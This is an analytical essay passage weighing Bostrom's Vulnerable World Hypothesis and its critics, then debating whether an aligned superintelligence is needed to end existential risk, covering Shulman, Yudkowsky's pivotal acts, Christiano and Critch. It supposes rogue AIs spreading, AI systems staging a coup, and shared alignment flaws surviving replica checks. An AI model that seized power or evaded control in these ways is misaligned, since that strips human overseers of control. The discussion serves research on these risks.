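In a Type-2b vulnerability, many ordinary actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so the world faces 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. No driver in that world could cause the devastation alone. He also imagines an action that saves each person a small fraction of their yearly income but ruins civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving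 of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people were twice as altruistic, so that it took a 2% saving to tempt them, they would avert disaster only in the narrow range of cases where the saving is between 1% and 2%.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who first use it accidentally cause devastation. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and they were right. Nine years later, American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. If the atmosphere could have ignited and the Los Alamos calculation had missed it, the 1945 test would have ended life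 on Earth.

Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if it would happen even to a well-coordinated world that looked at the evidence and reasonably decided to proceed. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, he would class the resulting disaster as Type-2a, because rivalry drove them to it. His clearer example of Type-0 is a particle physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into "strange matter", though physicists consider the chance of this negligible.

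### The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred, but he offers no data for this. In a world of about 8 billion people, one in a million is about 8,000. If easy nukes were available to everyone and each attack killed a million people, 1,200 attacks would reach his threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths. That would require 15% of the 8,000 to succeed.

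Better mental health care or less extremism might shrink the group, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. The effect is small because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. Cutting the group from 8,000 people to 4,000 helps only if the weapon requires between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. If it requires 1,000, ten or one, enough people would remain.

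Bostrom suggests spreading one's uncertainty evenly across orders of magnitude. Given a new technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, it is then roughly as likely that the true figure is a million as that it is ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Let R be the size of the residual, and suppose that the number of attackers required is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to some large number. The chance that R people are enough is then proportional to the logarithm of R, and halving the group lowers the risk by the fraction

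log 2 / log R

For R = 8,000 this is 7.7%, in the middle of Bostrom's range. Larger cuts don't do much better:

| People left in the residual | Cut in the group | Type-1 risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | none | 100% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 92% |
| 800 | 90% | 74% |
| 80 | 99% | 49% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 23% |

These figures assume that everyone in the residual can use the weapon, which may be far from true when a technology is new. Suppose only 100,000 specialists have the skill to use it, and one in a million such people would use it to destroy the world. The chance that even one such attacker exists is about 10%, and halving the proportion of would-be attackers cuts that to about 5%. So screening people who work in certain laboratories could be quite effective in the first years of a dangerous technology. Bostrom makes this point, but he expects the advantage to disappear as the technology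 becomes easier to use.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that totalitarian governments and ideologies drive people into the residual, so its membership is not fixed. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. The worry is reasonable, although his main illustration is fictional. But on Bostrom's assumptions, doubling the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 raises Type-1 risk by only about 8%. The residual's size matters much more while few people have the weapon, so deradicalization, the remedy Ćirković proposes, would do the most good then.

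### Open, closed and permanent vulnerabilities

A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers a dangerous capability. It closes when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to limit the damage to an acceptable level, or when people lose the ability to use the dangerous technology. Forgetting how to make the technology may not be enough, since a civilization that no longer knew how to make nuclear weapons could still have old ones.

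The world is permanently vulnerable if people keep the capability to cause destruction and no technology can protect against it. Bostrom thinks there may be no such protection against nuclear weapons. He also allows that destruction might still have the advantage over protection at "technological maturity", when humanity has come close to the greatest feasible control over nature. In that case, better science would never remove the vulnerability.

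A permanently vulnerable world can still avoid catastrophe. Bostrom calls the world "stabilized" against a vulnerability if it has left the semi-anarchic condition in a way that prevents disaster. People could still build a dangerous weapon, for example, but police or international institutions would reliably stop anyone from using it. This protection lasts only as long as the institutions do, whereas a cheap vaccine or an effective shield might keep working under a bad government.

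The difference between permanent and temporary vulnerabilities matters a great deal over long periods. Suppose humanity eventually eliminates every danger except one permanent vulnerability, which carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of survival would then halve about every 6,900 years. A world with no permanent vulnerabilities could do much better if it closed each new one quickly enough. Whether technology keeps risk high for good therefore depends on whether some vulnerabilities can never be closed, and on how fast new ones appear compared with how fast defences close old ones.

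### Whether the urn is a good model

Ćirković calls the urn "quite suspicious" as a model of the real world. New technologies grow out of older ones through steps that engineers can explain, so he thinks researchers could map them in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. They could then find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He also considers Bostrom's conditional ambiguous, because "technological development continues" doesn't specify what kind of development. If people avoid the dangerous branches, technology can continue to develop without anyone reaching the dangerous capabilities, so strictly speaking Bostrom's conclusion does not follow. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework, not criticisms of it.

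The argument has a logical gap, but it is easy to repair. Bostrom is evidently thinking of technology as it is developed now, by many independent inventors, since he describes the urn as surrounded by "a throng of scuffling prospectors". Avoiding a dangerous branch of technology works only if every inventor avoids it. If the world could reliably ensure that, even when a country saw a military advantage in going ahead, the world would already have left the semi-anarchic condition as Bostrom defines it.

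The map would also be hard to make. Ćirković compares its makers to a good car mechanic, who knows which parts tend to fail without knowing every part in detail. But mechanics learn this from many broken cars, and mapmakers have no comparable set of failed civilizations to study. A map detailed enough to mark a black ball might also show people how to reach it, which was Szilard's problem. Nielsen suspects something similar has already happened with AI, where early warnings of danger seem to have inspired several people to start what became the leading companies.

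Other critics object to how the balls are coloured. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2018 draft, one commenter suggested that drawing a white ball can lighten the balls still in the urn. For example, a century of medical progress has made a human-caused pandemic less dangerous. Another thought that all the balls are grey, because people understand the steps that lead to an invention and adjust their laws to deal with it. Nielsen likewise says that a technology's destructiveness depends on everything around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with flame-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends on people's immune systems.

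These are good objections to the picture of balls with fixed colours. They have little effect on the hypothesis itself, because Bostrom states it in terms of a set of capabilities and already allows that defences can close a vulnerability. He also suggests fixes to the picture, such as balls whose texture hints at their colour and elastic bands that pull related inventions out together. But if some inventions make others safer, their order matters, and certain balls may be dangerous only if drawn too early.

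### Whether every danger has an antidote

Maxwell Tabarrok takes this idea furthest in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He assumes that each dangerous technology has at least one "antidote", and that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe. For engineered diseases, the antidote might be cheap vaccines or better protective equipment. Even easily made nuclear weapons might have one, if people used nuclear energy to live so far apart that no bomb could kill many of them. On these assumptions, developing many technologies at once improves the odds, because an antidote may arrive together with the danger. Faster progress also helps, because it shortens the wait between a danger and its antidote.

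Faster research can reduce the risk from a vulnerability by producing an antidote sooner. Suppose a vulnerability carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and researchers find the antidote after ten years. The total risk is about 10%. If all research goes twice as fast, the antidote arrives after five years and the risk falls to about 5%. But the antidote also has to be put into use. If building the factories or negotiating the treaty takes ten years however fast research goes, doubling the pace of research leaves the risk of each vulnerability at 10% and makes new ones appear twice as often. The ban on CFCs, for example, began to take effect some fifteen years after scientists discovered the danger. Faster research also doesn't help against a Type-0 accident, in which the first use of a technology causes the catastrophe.

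Tabarrok supports his assumption by estimating that people have made about 500 million inventions and discoveries without drawing a black ball. He concludes that black balls must be very rare and that there should be more than enough white ones to serve as antidotes. That doesn't follow, because a rare danger needs its own particular antidote, however many unrelated inventions there are. Hundreds of millions of harmless inventions have not included a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, for example. Tabarrok acknowledges that his count is also little reassurance about the future. If each batch of 100,000 inventions has a 0.007% chance of causing a catastrophe, a world that makes three billion inventions a year has only a 12% chance of avoiding one for a year. He thinks invention could reach that pace in two centuries if it keeps growing as it has.

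His other assumption, that a fully developed civilization would be safe, rules out permanent vulnerabilities from the start. This may be correct, but Bostrom leaves the question open. Tabarrok's argument that a global surveillance state could itself be a catastrophe is stronger, although he overstates Bostrom's position. He reads Bostrom as recommending continuous surveillance of everyone even if the hypothesis has only a small chance of being true. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, Bostrom says this would be necessary if somebody discovered a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use. Otherwise, he says only that the case for surveillance grows with the probability of the hypothesis.

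### Looking for evidence

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) questions a common claim in the technology industry that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and so on. He had never seen a data series that showed this for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than two thousand years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also need large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

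This is a serious problem for anyone who says the world is already becoming more vulnerable to individuals. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a sudden discovery could cause a catastrophe, as one of Nielsen's examples illustrates. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then their chemists learn to produce a little oxygen and a hot spark. The magnesium catches fire, the heat breaks down the carbon dioxide and releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but if it works, the inhabitants would have recorded no fire damage in any year before that fire.

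Nielsen thinks the argument that any easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance is sound for things that happen often in nature. It is weak for things that require an unlikely arrangement of matter, because chance produces only a tiny share of the possible arrangements. Someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones, and new weapons usually come from that kind of search.

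Hanson's evidence also concerns only small actors, so it doesn't apply to Type-2a vulnerabilities. The destructive power of states has grown, and the superpowers had 70,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1986. Scholars disagree about how close they came to using them. Bostrom cites one estimate that the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war was below 50%, while Kenneth Waltz, John Mueller and others believe the danger was always very low.

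Hanson still worries that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme but unlikely scenarios might favour stronger government while equally extreme ones might favour weaker government, and weighing them against each other is very hard. Bostrom largely concedes this, since he says almost nothing about the dangers of stronger government and leaves the overall judgement to others.

Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop. Even someone who invented a cheap doomsday weapon would not have shown that the invention was close to inevitable. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if the world order stays as it is. There are many positions in between. Nielsen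 complains that most people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly world without defending it. He is right that both views need an argument, and the record so far doesn't decide between them. Fire, nuclear explosions and pandemics were all hard to foresee, which is a reason for caution, but we can't infer from them how many similar surprises remain.

### Collapse without a black ball

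David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) argues that civilization could destroy itself even if it never invents a single technology that destroys it by default. As useful technologies accumulate, they come to depend on one another, and the whole system may become so fragile that a shock eventually brings it down. Farmers once needed a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from a neighbour if something went wrong. Today's farms rely on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and a failure in any of these can affect thousands of farms on the same day.

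Manheim's basic model is a system that works only if all its N parts work. If part i has a chance Fᵢ of failing, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If a system fails when any one of its 100 parts fails, and each part has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the system has a 63% chance of failing that year. If every part has an independent backup, this drops to 1%. So complexity is dangerous mainly when backups are missing or fail together with the parts they are meant to replace. For example, when a tsunami in Japan closed a pigment factory in 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it.

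Manheim argues that companies will spend too little on preventing such failures, because a firm that goes bankrupt bears only its own losses and not those it causes elsewhere. He also argues that moderate precautions can backfire by making failures rarer, which gives people time to build larger systems on top of the weak point and to forget how they managed without those systems. Better policing or kinder motives would not help, since no one intends any harm.

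Manheim says he would be wrong if critical systems such as farming and transport came to favour robust technologies over efficient ones, if society grew so rich that it could easily afford spare capacity, or if engineers got good at finding weak points before they fail. Computer networks already stay up even though individual computers break down all the time, because their designers planned for it. His real examples, such as a shortage of car paint and a brief outage at a software company, were also far from catastrophic. He makes a good case that hidden dependence is common, but a much weaker one that it will end in global collapse.

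Manheim regards his hypothesis as compatible with Bostrom's, and it fits quite well as a form of Type-2b vulnerability, in which many firms each save a little money and together produce a disaster. It gives a different reason why risk might stay high, because even a world that had dealt with every terrorist and arms race would have to keep reducing its own fragility.

### From vulnerability to lasting risk

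The hypothesis offers an explanation of how technology could keep risk high, which the persistence claim needs. Inventors keep adding capabilities that nobody can take away. Each new vulnerability adds to the yearly risk until a defence closes it, and some may never close. If new ones open at least as fast as old ones close, the risk will not fall by itself. This is a possible answer to Thorstad's critics, who asked why high risk should last when humanity has been fairly safe for most of its history.

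But Bostrom doesn't say how soon the dangerous capabilities might arrive, or over what period devastation has to be "extremely likely" once they do. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 10% over a century and 95% over 3,000 years. If 3,000 years counts, any lasting risk of that size makes the hypothesis true, and the hypothesis adds little to the persistence claim. If the period is a few years, as in his example of a germ that a small team can make, the hypothesis is about a technology far worse than any existing weapon. Humanity might then be fairly safe for centuries before such a technology appeared, and could use the time to prepare.

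The low bar for devastation also weakens the link between Bostrom's hypothesis and the case for accepting the dangers of superintelligence. That case depends on the risk of existential catastrophe, and a disaster that kills 15% of humanity would probably leave billions of people able to rebuild. Even the pessimistic version of the "easy nukes" scenario has survivors, who might go through repeated cycles of devastation and rebuilding. That would be terrible, but Bostrom's hypothesis can be true without any of these disasters being existential. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe and sets it aside. Extinction would be easier to avoid if people lived on other planets, although one participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that some dangers, such as a hostile superintelligence, could follow them there.

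Bostrom's hypothesis also does not imply that only superintelligence could help. Protective technology might close a vulnerability, and Bostrom proposes much stronger policing and global governance, neither of which requires superintelligence. The argument that humanity must eventually gamble on superintelligence requires near-certainty that risk will otherwise stay high, and the hypothesis cannot provide this because Bostrom himself considers it an open question.

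## How superintelligence would protect us, and the case that nothing weaker can

If technology will keep yearly risk high unless something decisive changes, an aligned superintelligence might be that change. People who expect it to protect humanity have several quite different mechanisms in mind. Each addresses some of Bostrom's vulnerabilities but not others.

### What a superintelligence could do

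The simplest mechanism is research. An AI that greatly outperforms human scientists could design vaccines, sensors and protective equipment soon after a threat appears, or even before. That would shorten the time we are exposed, which helps most against Type-1 vulnerabilities, where a few people with an easily made weapon could devastate the world. It might also prevent some Type-0 accidents. A much better physicist might have caught the mistake about lithium that led scientists to underestimate the yield of the Castle Bravo test. But research helps only if a defence exists and there is time to deploy it. It also has to favour defenders, since the same AI could presumably design weapons just as quickly.

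If a weapon has no technical defence, AI could still stop the people who want to use it. Carl Shulman's seven reasons for optimism first appeared as a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, an EA Forum essay about long-run risk. A follow-up comment describes what AI policing might look like. The solar system could support trillions of AGIs for every person alive today, plenty to block terrorist attacks. This assumes that people can trust the AI systems that run the armed forces and most of the economy not to stage a coup.

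Such a police force would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose that each of the 8,000 or so people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual makes one attempt with a germ that would cause disaster if released once. Police who stop 99.9% of the attempts would miss eight. To keep the chance of disaster down to 1%, they could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. This is a good reason to think that policing a world where such weapons are very easy to make would take superhuman ability. But if the weapon requires a rare machine or material, the police can watch that instead of everyone, which is much closer to ordinary police work.

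An aligned superintelligence might also protect people from other AIs. The follow-up comment bases this argument on "free energy", meaning unused resources that a newcomer could exploit. Today a runaway AI could multiply very fast because so much of the solar system's energy and material is unclaimed. Once aligned AIs have spread through the solar system, they would vastly outnumber any rogue system, which would have no special advantage over them. This works only if the aligned AIs get there first and if numbers decide the contest. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that good AIs would reliably win, partly because attack may be easier than defence and partly because people may not trust even a good AI with the powers it would need. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that an AI that obeys its owners has to stay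 within the law as they do, and the law might forbid it to shut down a rogue system on somebody else's computers.

War between states is a Type-2a vulnerability, and policing individuals does little to prevent it. The follow-up comment suggests that states could sign binding treaties to give up weapons of mass destruction and have AGI systems enforce them. The parties would build and inspect these systems together, so that each could check that the systems would act only against a side that broke the treaty. Governments would then no longer need to strike first out of fear. The same arrangement could deal with Type-2b vulnerabilities, for instance by enforcing an emissions limit that everyone supports but nobody wants to obey alone. The proposal assumes that inspectors can tell what a very capable AI will do in a crisis, which is a large part of the unsolved alignment problem.

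An enforcer that no state could resist would come close to what Bostrom calls a "singleton". According to *What is lock-in?*, he introduced the term in 2005 for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A superintelligence could be a singleton, but so could a world government run by humans. Either would end arms races, because no rivals would be left. The reason to expect that it would take a superintelligence is that no human government has ever ruled the whole world, and those that ruled large parts of it did not stay the same for long.

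The case that superintelligence would be enough to protect us depends most on whether it could keep risk low after reducing it. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The aims of human institutions change because their leaders die, their successors want other things, and each generation reads the founding documents differently. An institution that runs on AI could store a detailed record of its aims, along with digital minds able to interpret that record in new situations. It could keep many copies, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed.

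Keeping more copies makes it much less likely that most of them will be corrupt at once. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, and the institution resets every copy once a year to the version that most of them share. With three copies, the chance that a majority is corrupt in any year is about 0.03%. With eleven, it is about one in two billion. But this assumes that the copies fail independently. If they all had the same subtle flaw in their alignment from the start, comparing them would not reveal it, and the institution would preserve the flaw.

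This kind of stability lets a good treaty or police force last, though it would preserve a tyranny equally well. It doesn't close any vulnerability by itself. Lasting institutions matter most if some vulnerabilities are permanent and nothing else can contain them.

The last mechanism is settling space, so that a disaster in one place leaves the others unharmed. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of perishing in a given century, the chance of all ten perishing in that century would be only about one in ten million. A danger with even a 0.1% chance of destroying all ten at once would be roughly ten thousand times as likely to end humanity as separate local disasters. A hostile AI is the obvious example of such a danger. Sagan proposed space settlement without any superintelligence, and superintelligence would mainly make it faster.

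### Shulman's seven reasons

Shulman's list combines some of these mechanisms with others that have little to do with AI. The essay he was answering had estimated that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years, because old threats linger, new ones keep appearing, and both come within reach of more people. Shulman's list was his case for expecting a far longer future. He does not say which of his reasons require a superintelligence, but most of them are fairly easy to sort:

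| Shulman's reason | Main danger | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | Asteroids, eruptions | No |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization stop disease | Natural and engineered pandemics | No |
| Neutral countries can withstand a nuclear winter | Other countries' nuclear wars | No |
| Local production lets industry regrow after a disruption | Collapse of supply chains | Probably not, though better automation would help |
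| Space settlement makes local disasters survivable | Disasters confined to one world | Probably not, though it would take longer without it |
| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI | Hostile AI | Perhaps, depending on how capable the hostile AI is |
| Advanced technology keeps good policies stable | War and weapons of mass destruction | Not for decades, but probably for billions of years |

The first five reasons concern familiar physical dangers, and addressing them doesn't clearly require a superintelligence. Detecting a virus in the air or killing it with a lamp is an ordinary engineering problem, even if nobody has yet solved it cheaply enough. Superintelligence matters mainly for the last two, which involve defeating other powerful AIs or maintaining an arrangement for longer than any human institution has lasted. So someone who worries mostly about engineered disease has much less reason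 to think superintelligence is necessary than someone who worries mostly about AI.

Shulman's seventh reason also contains the more general argument that an unstable world is likely to end up in some stable situation, because it keeps changing until it happens to reach one. That is plausible, but extinction is stable too. Suppose that each century brings a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance that people establish a safe and lasting order. Humanity then has a one in three chance of reaching safety before it dies out. If a new technology raised the 10% to 40% without increasing the risk of extinction, the chance of reaching safety would rise to two in three. On these figures, superintelligence could greatly improve humanity's prospects without being the only way to survive.

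People disagree about how safe the stable situation would be. One reader of the list thought that misaligned AI alone might carry an extinction risk of 1 to 5% per century even in a world with aligned AI, and asked why anyone should expect the defenders to win 99.9% of the time. Another comment put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, comparable to the chance of meeting an alien civilization. At 1% per century, humanity's chance of survival would halve every 6,900 years, which might not count as the end of the time of perils. At one in a million, it would halve about every 70 million years.

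The lower figure rests on the argument that a rogue AI would find no free energy to grow on, but nobody in the discussion modelled such a contest. Shulman's stronger point is that his critic has to be more than 99% sure that humanity will never reach a safe and stable state, because anyone less certain should expect a very long future on average. This is an argument against pessimism about the whole future, whether the safe state comes from superintelligence or something else.

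### Yudkowsky's argument for a powerful AI

The best-known argument that weaker tools will fail comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The part that bears on necessity has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Within about two years of the first developer becoming able to build an AI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to do the same.
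2. Unless something stops them, at least one will build such an AI without aligning it.
3. People cannot stop them by ordinary means.
4. No AI weak enough to be safe by default could stop them either. **(This premise carries the argument.)**
5. Therefore only an AI powerful enough to be dangerous, and successfully aligned, can stop them.

Yudkowsky calls an AI "passively safe" if it could do little harm even if its designers had failed to align it. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. Preventing that would take a pivotal act, which he usually illustrates with an AI that builds microscopic machines to melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He does not recommend doing this, and he says the example mildly overestimates the power that the real task would require.

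Yudkowsky gives two main reasons for thinking that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. The first is that the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the developer who would try, so stopping them would take an AI that can do things its makers could not have worked out themselves. The second is that training such an AI only on harmless tasks would not make it safe, because abilities carry over from one task to another. A system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Likewise, an AI that can engineer machines to destroy chips could also engineer machines that kill people, and only its alignment keeps it from doing so.

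In an online debate with Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky said that if the act needed to save the world "didn't require superintelligence, we could go do that thing right now", and that he knew of nothing human beings could do. But even if people can't do it now, it may not require superintelligence. Governments that will not restrict AI today might do so after a frightening accident. Many possible systems are also more capable than an ordinary computer program but weaker than a superintelligence, and some of them might help.

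Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pressed Yudkowsky on systems in between. Ngo thought an AI trained only to prove theorems or answer scientific questions could become far better than people at this without wanting to do anything in the world, and that such AIs might then help solve alignment. Yudkowsky answered that he would be extremely interested in a pivotal act that required only new theorems, and he accepted that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach. But he thought helping with alignment was much more dangerous than proving theorems, because it involves writing AI code and understanding human psychology in detail. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics without any catastrophe. That fits Ngo's expectation, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, since Yudkowsky had not ruled it out and nobody has found a theorem that would stop a rival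 developer.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that the AI must be powerful enough to be dangerous, which is slightly weaker than the claim that it must be a superintelligence. An AI with superhuman engineering skill but a poor grasp of human psychology might be able to melt every GPU without being a superintelligence. Yudkowsky himself would want the system to think about as few dangerous subjects as possible. The narrower AI could still kill everyone if its designers made a mistake, so the difference is not very reassuring in practice.

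### Rival AI and the other dangers

Yudkowsky's argument concerns protection from one technology. Melting every GPU would not remove nuclear arsenals or stop someone from engineering a virus with a laboratory and ordinary computers. By Ord's estimates, a pivotal act that removed all existential risk from unaligned AI would still leave a risk of about one in fifteen over the century from everything else. Extending the argument to every dangerous technology would require showing, for each one, that people cannot contain it even with help from passively safe AI. This looks doubtful for engineered disease, because many of the defences on Shulman's list are ordinary engineering.

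MIRI's more recent work has the same focus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the institute's governance team, discusses dangers such as AI-assisted surveillance and police states, but concludes that humanity could probably survive them. Its main concern is an AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.

The argument is also unusual because the danger and the remedy are the same kind of technology. Someone who fears a plague wants AI because it might cure the plague, whereas Yudkowsky argues that people need a powerful aligned AI because others are about to build a powerful unaligned one. If nobody were going to build the unaligned one, this reason for accepting the risk would disappear. He acknowledges this in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the deadline unless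 progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He evidently thought such a halt was unachievable.

MIRI, the organization that did most to popularize pivotal acts, now campaigns for the kind of political solution that Yudkowsky's third premise rules out. The 2025 proposal is for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates the case for a wider audience. The premise may still be true, since no such agreement exists. But it has to hold for as long as humanity might wait, and MIRI's strategy now depends on its being wrong for at least a while. The agreement is meant to postpone superintelligence, so its supporters can still think that humanity will eventually need one.

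### From a pivotal act to a pivotal process

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that no pivotal act is needed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, he says aligned AI systems could lower the risk gradually by speeding up alignment research, producing convincing demonstrations of the danger, and taking the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit. He also points out that a company able to melt the world's chips could impose any other policy it liked, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks preferring this route to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence that politics will fail. He agrees that persuading the whole world not to build powerful AI would be very difficult, but he puts the chance of success much higher than the overall chance Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

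Christiano presents most of his disagreements without arguing for them at length. The most important one concerns how suddenly dangerous AI will arrive. Yudkowsky imagines that AI systems will go quickly from being too weak to matter to being strong enough to kill everybody, which would leave no time for weaker systems to do much good. Christiano expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with exotic technology, slightly less capable ones will have transformed research, including alignment research. A long series of useful but manageable systems would then have years to make the world safer, and premise 4 would matter much less, because no single system would have to make the world safe by itself.

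The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes a position between the two. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no passively safe AI could by itself turn the world from its dangerous path, and that humanity needs a large change of direction. But he thinks many institutions should make this change together, through what he calls a "pivotal process". His example is an "immune system" against rogue AI. The whole internet would become far more secure, and a network of devices would stand ready to disable, with an electromagnetic pulse, any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. If one company forced this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. A pivotal process would reach the same outcome through various states and companies, which would design the devices, pass the necessary laws and install the equipment on their own territory.

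Critch prefers a pivotal process for two reasons. People can carry it out piecemeal instead of changing the whole world at once, and it is less likely to frighten everyone else. A laboratory known to be planning to destroy its competitors' chips would give those competitors a strong motive to hurry. It would also have to recruit people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its own managers might reasonably fear those recruits. Critch claims only that a pivotal process is safer and more practical to attempt, not that it will succeed.

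Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds gentler because it leaves out the unpleasant parts. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about a country that refused. A defender of pivotal acts replied that coordination takes time. If the first group able to build AGI has only a year or two before the next one catches up, every extra committee slows down the careful developers and leaves less time for alignment. The same person suggested a milder act, using AGI to make working digital copies of the best human thinkers, who could keep watch on AI projects and intervene selectively.

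These are fair objections to Critch's example, which would need a powerful enforcer, but they give less support to the necessity claim. Yudkowsky's fourth premise is about what a weak AI could do for a developer who faces opponents of similar strength. Governments are not in that position, because they can inspect data centres and seize chips by law, which no company can do without a superhuman weapon. They could also use many modest AI systems to help them. The argument therefore needs its third premise, that people cannot stop dangerous developers by ordinary means, just as much as its fourth, and the third is a political forecast rather than a claim about the limits of weak AI.

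### Defences that only buy time

A more general argument for necessity covers every dangerous technology. Nielsen has suggested in a later essay on superintelligence that people should concentrate on building up society's defences, for example by speeding up protective technologies. A reader on LessWrong answered that this misses the main reason for working on alignment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

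1. Technology will keep producing serious dangers.
2. Every defence short of an aligned superintelligence is imperfect, and imperfect defences only buy time. **(This premise carries the argument.)**
3. An aligned superintelligence could reach a degree of perfection that human institutions cannot, and so keep the world safe for good.
4. Therefore only an aligned superintelligence can end the danger.

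The arithmetic of yearly risk makes the second premise true of a fixed defence but false of defences that keep improving fast enough. Repairing the premise would require explaining why improvement must stop. Perhaps the best explanation is that as long as people run the laboratories, missile forces and inspectorates, some of them will make mistakes or turn malicious, which may set a minimum level of risk that no reform can lower.

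That is a serious worry, but it isn't clear that the minimum is high. Airlines have made flying far safer over the decades with pilots who are as fallible as ever, mostly by designing aircraft and procedures so that one person's mistake rarely kills anyone. Some defences, such as ventilation systems that remove viruses from the air, need little human judgement once installed. A world of this kind might still be too risky to last a billion years, but it could easily be safe enough to last many thousands, which would leave plenty of time to find something better.

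The same test applies to the superintelligence. If its protection failed with a constant probability of one in 100,000 each year, humanity's chance of survival would halve every 69,000 years, so the superintelligence too would only have delayed catastrophe, though for a long time. To end the danger for good, its protection would have to keep improving or be almost perfect from the start. The LessWrong reader wrote of an aligned superintelligence "if it were possible", and claimed only that plans with weaker AI "mostly" fail to give a stable solution, but superintelligence is necessary only if all of those plans fail.

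## Whether superintelligence would end the danger or renew it

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues for the sufficiency claim from the definition of an aligned superintelligence. Because it is aligned, it would not itself be a source of existential risk, and because it is superintelligent, it "would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks". This doesn't follow from the definition. An aligned system does what somebody intends, and that person may intend harm. A superintelligent system thinks much better than people do, but some problems may have no solution.

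### Recipes for ruin

A superintelligence that speeds up science will presumably speed up the discovery of weapons too. Nielsen (2025) bases his argument in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) on this point. He believes people argue too much about whether a superintelligence would escape human control. He worries instead about the power it would confer, whether humans or machines use it.

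Nielsen calls a technology a "recipe for ruin" if it is cheap, easy to make and deploy, and capable of ending humanity or killing, say, more than 90% of people. Bostrom's threshold is much lower, at 15%. Nobody knows of such a recipe yet, but Nielsen offers some candidates. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognize them. Another involves a simple nuclear bomb. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor said he knew a way to make one that was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". At least two people later devised plausible designs of their own. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

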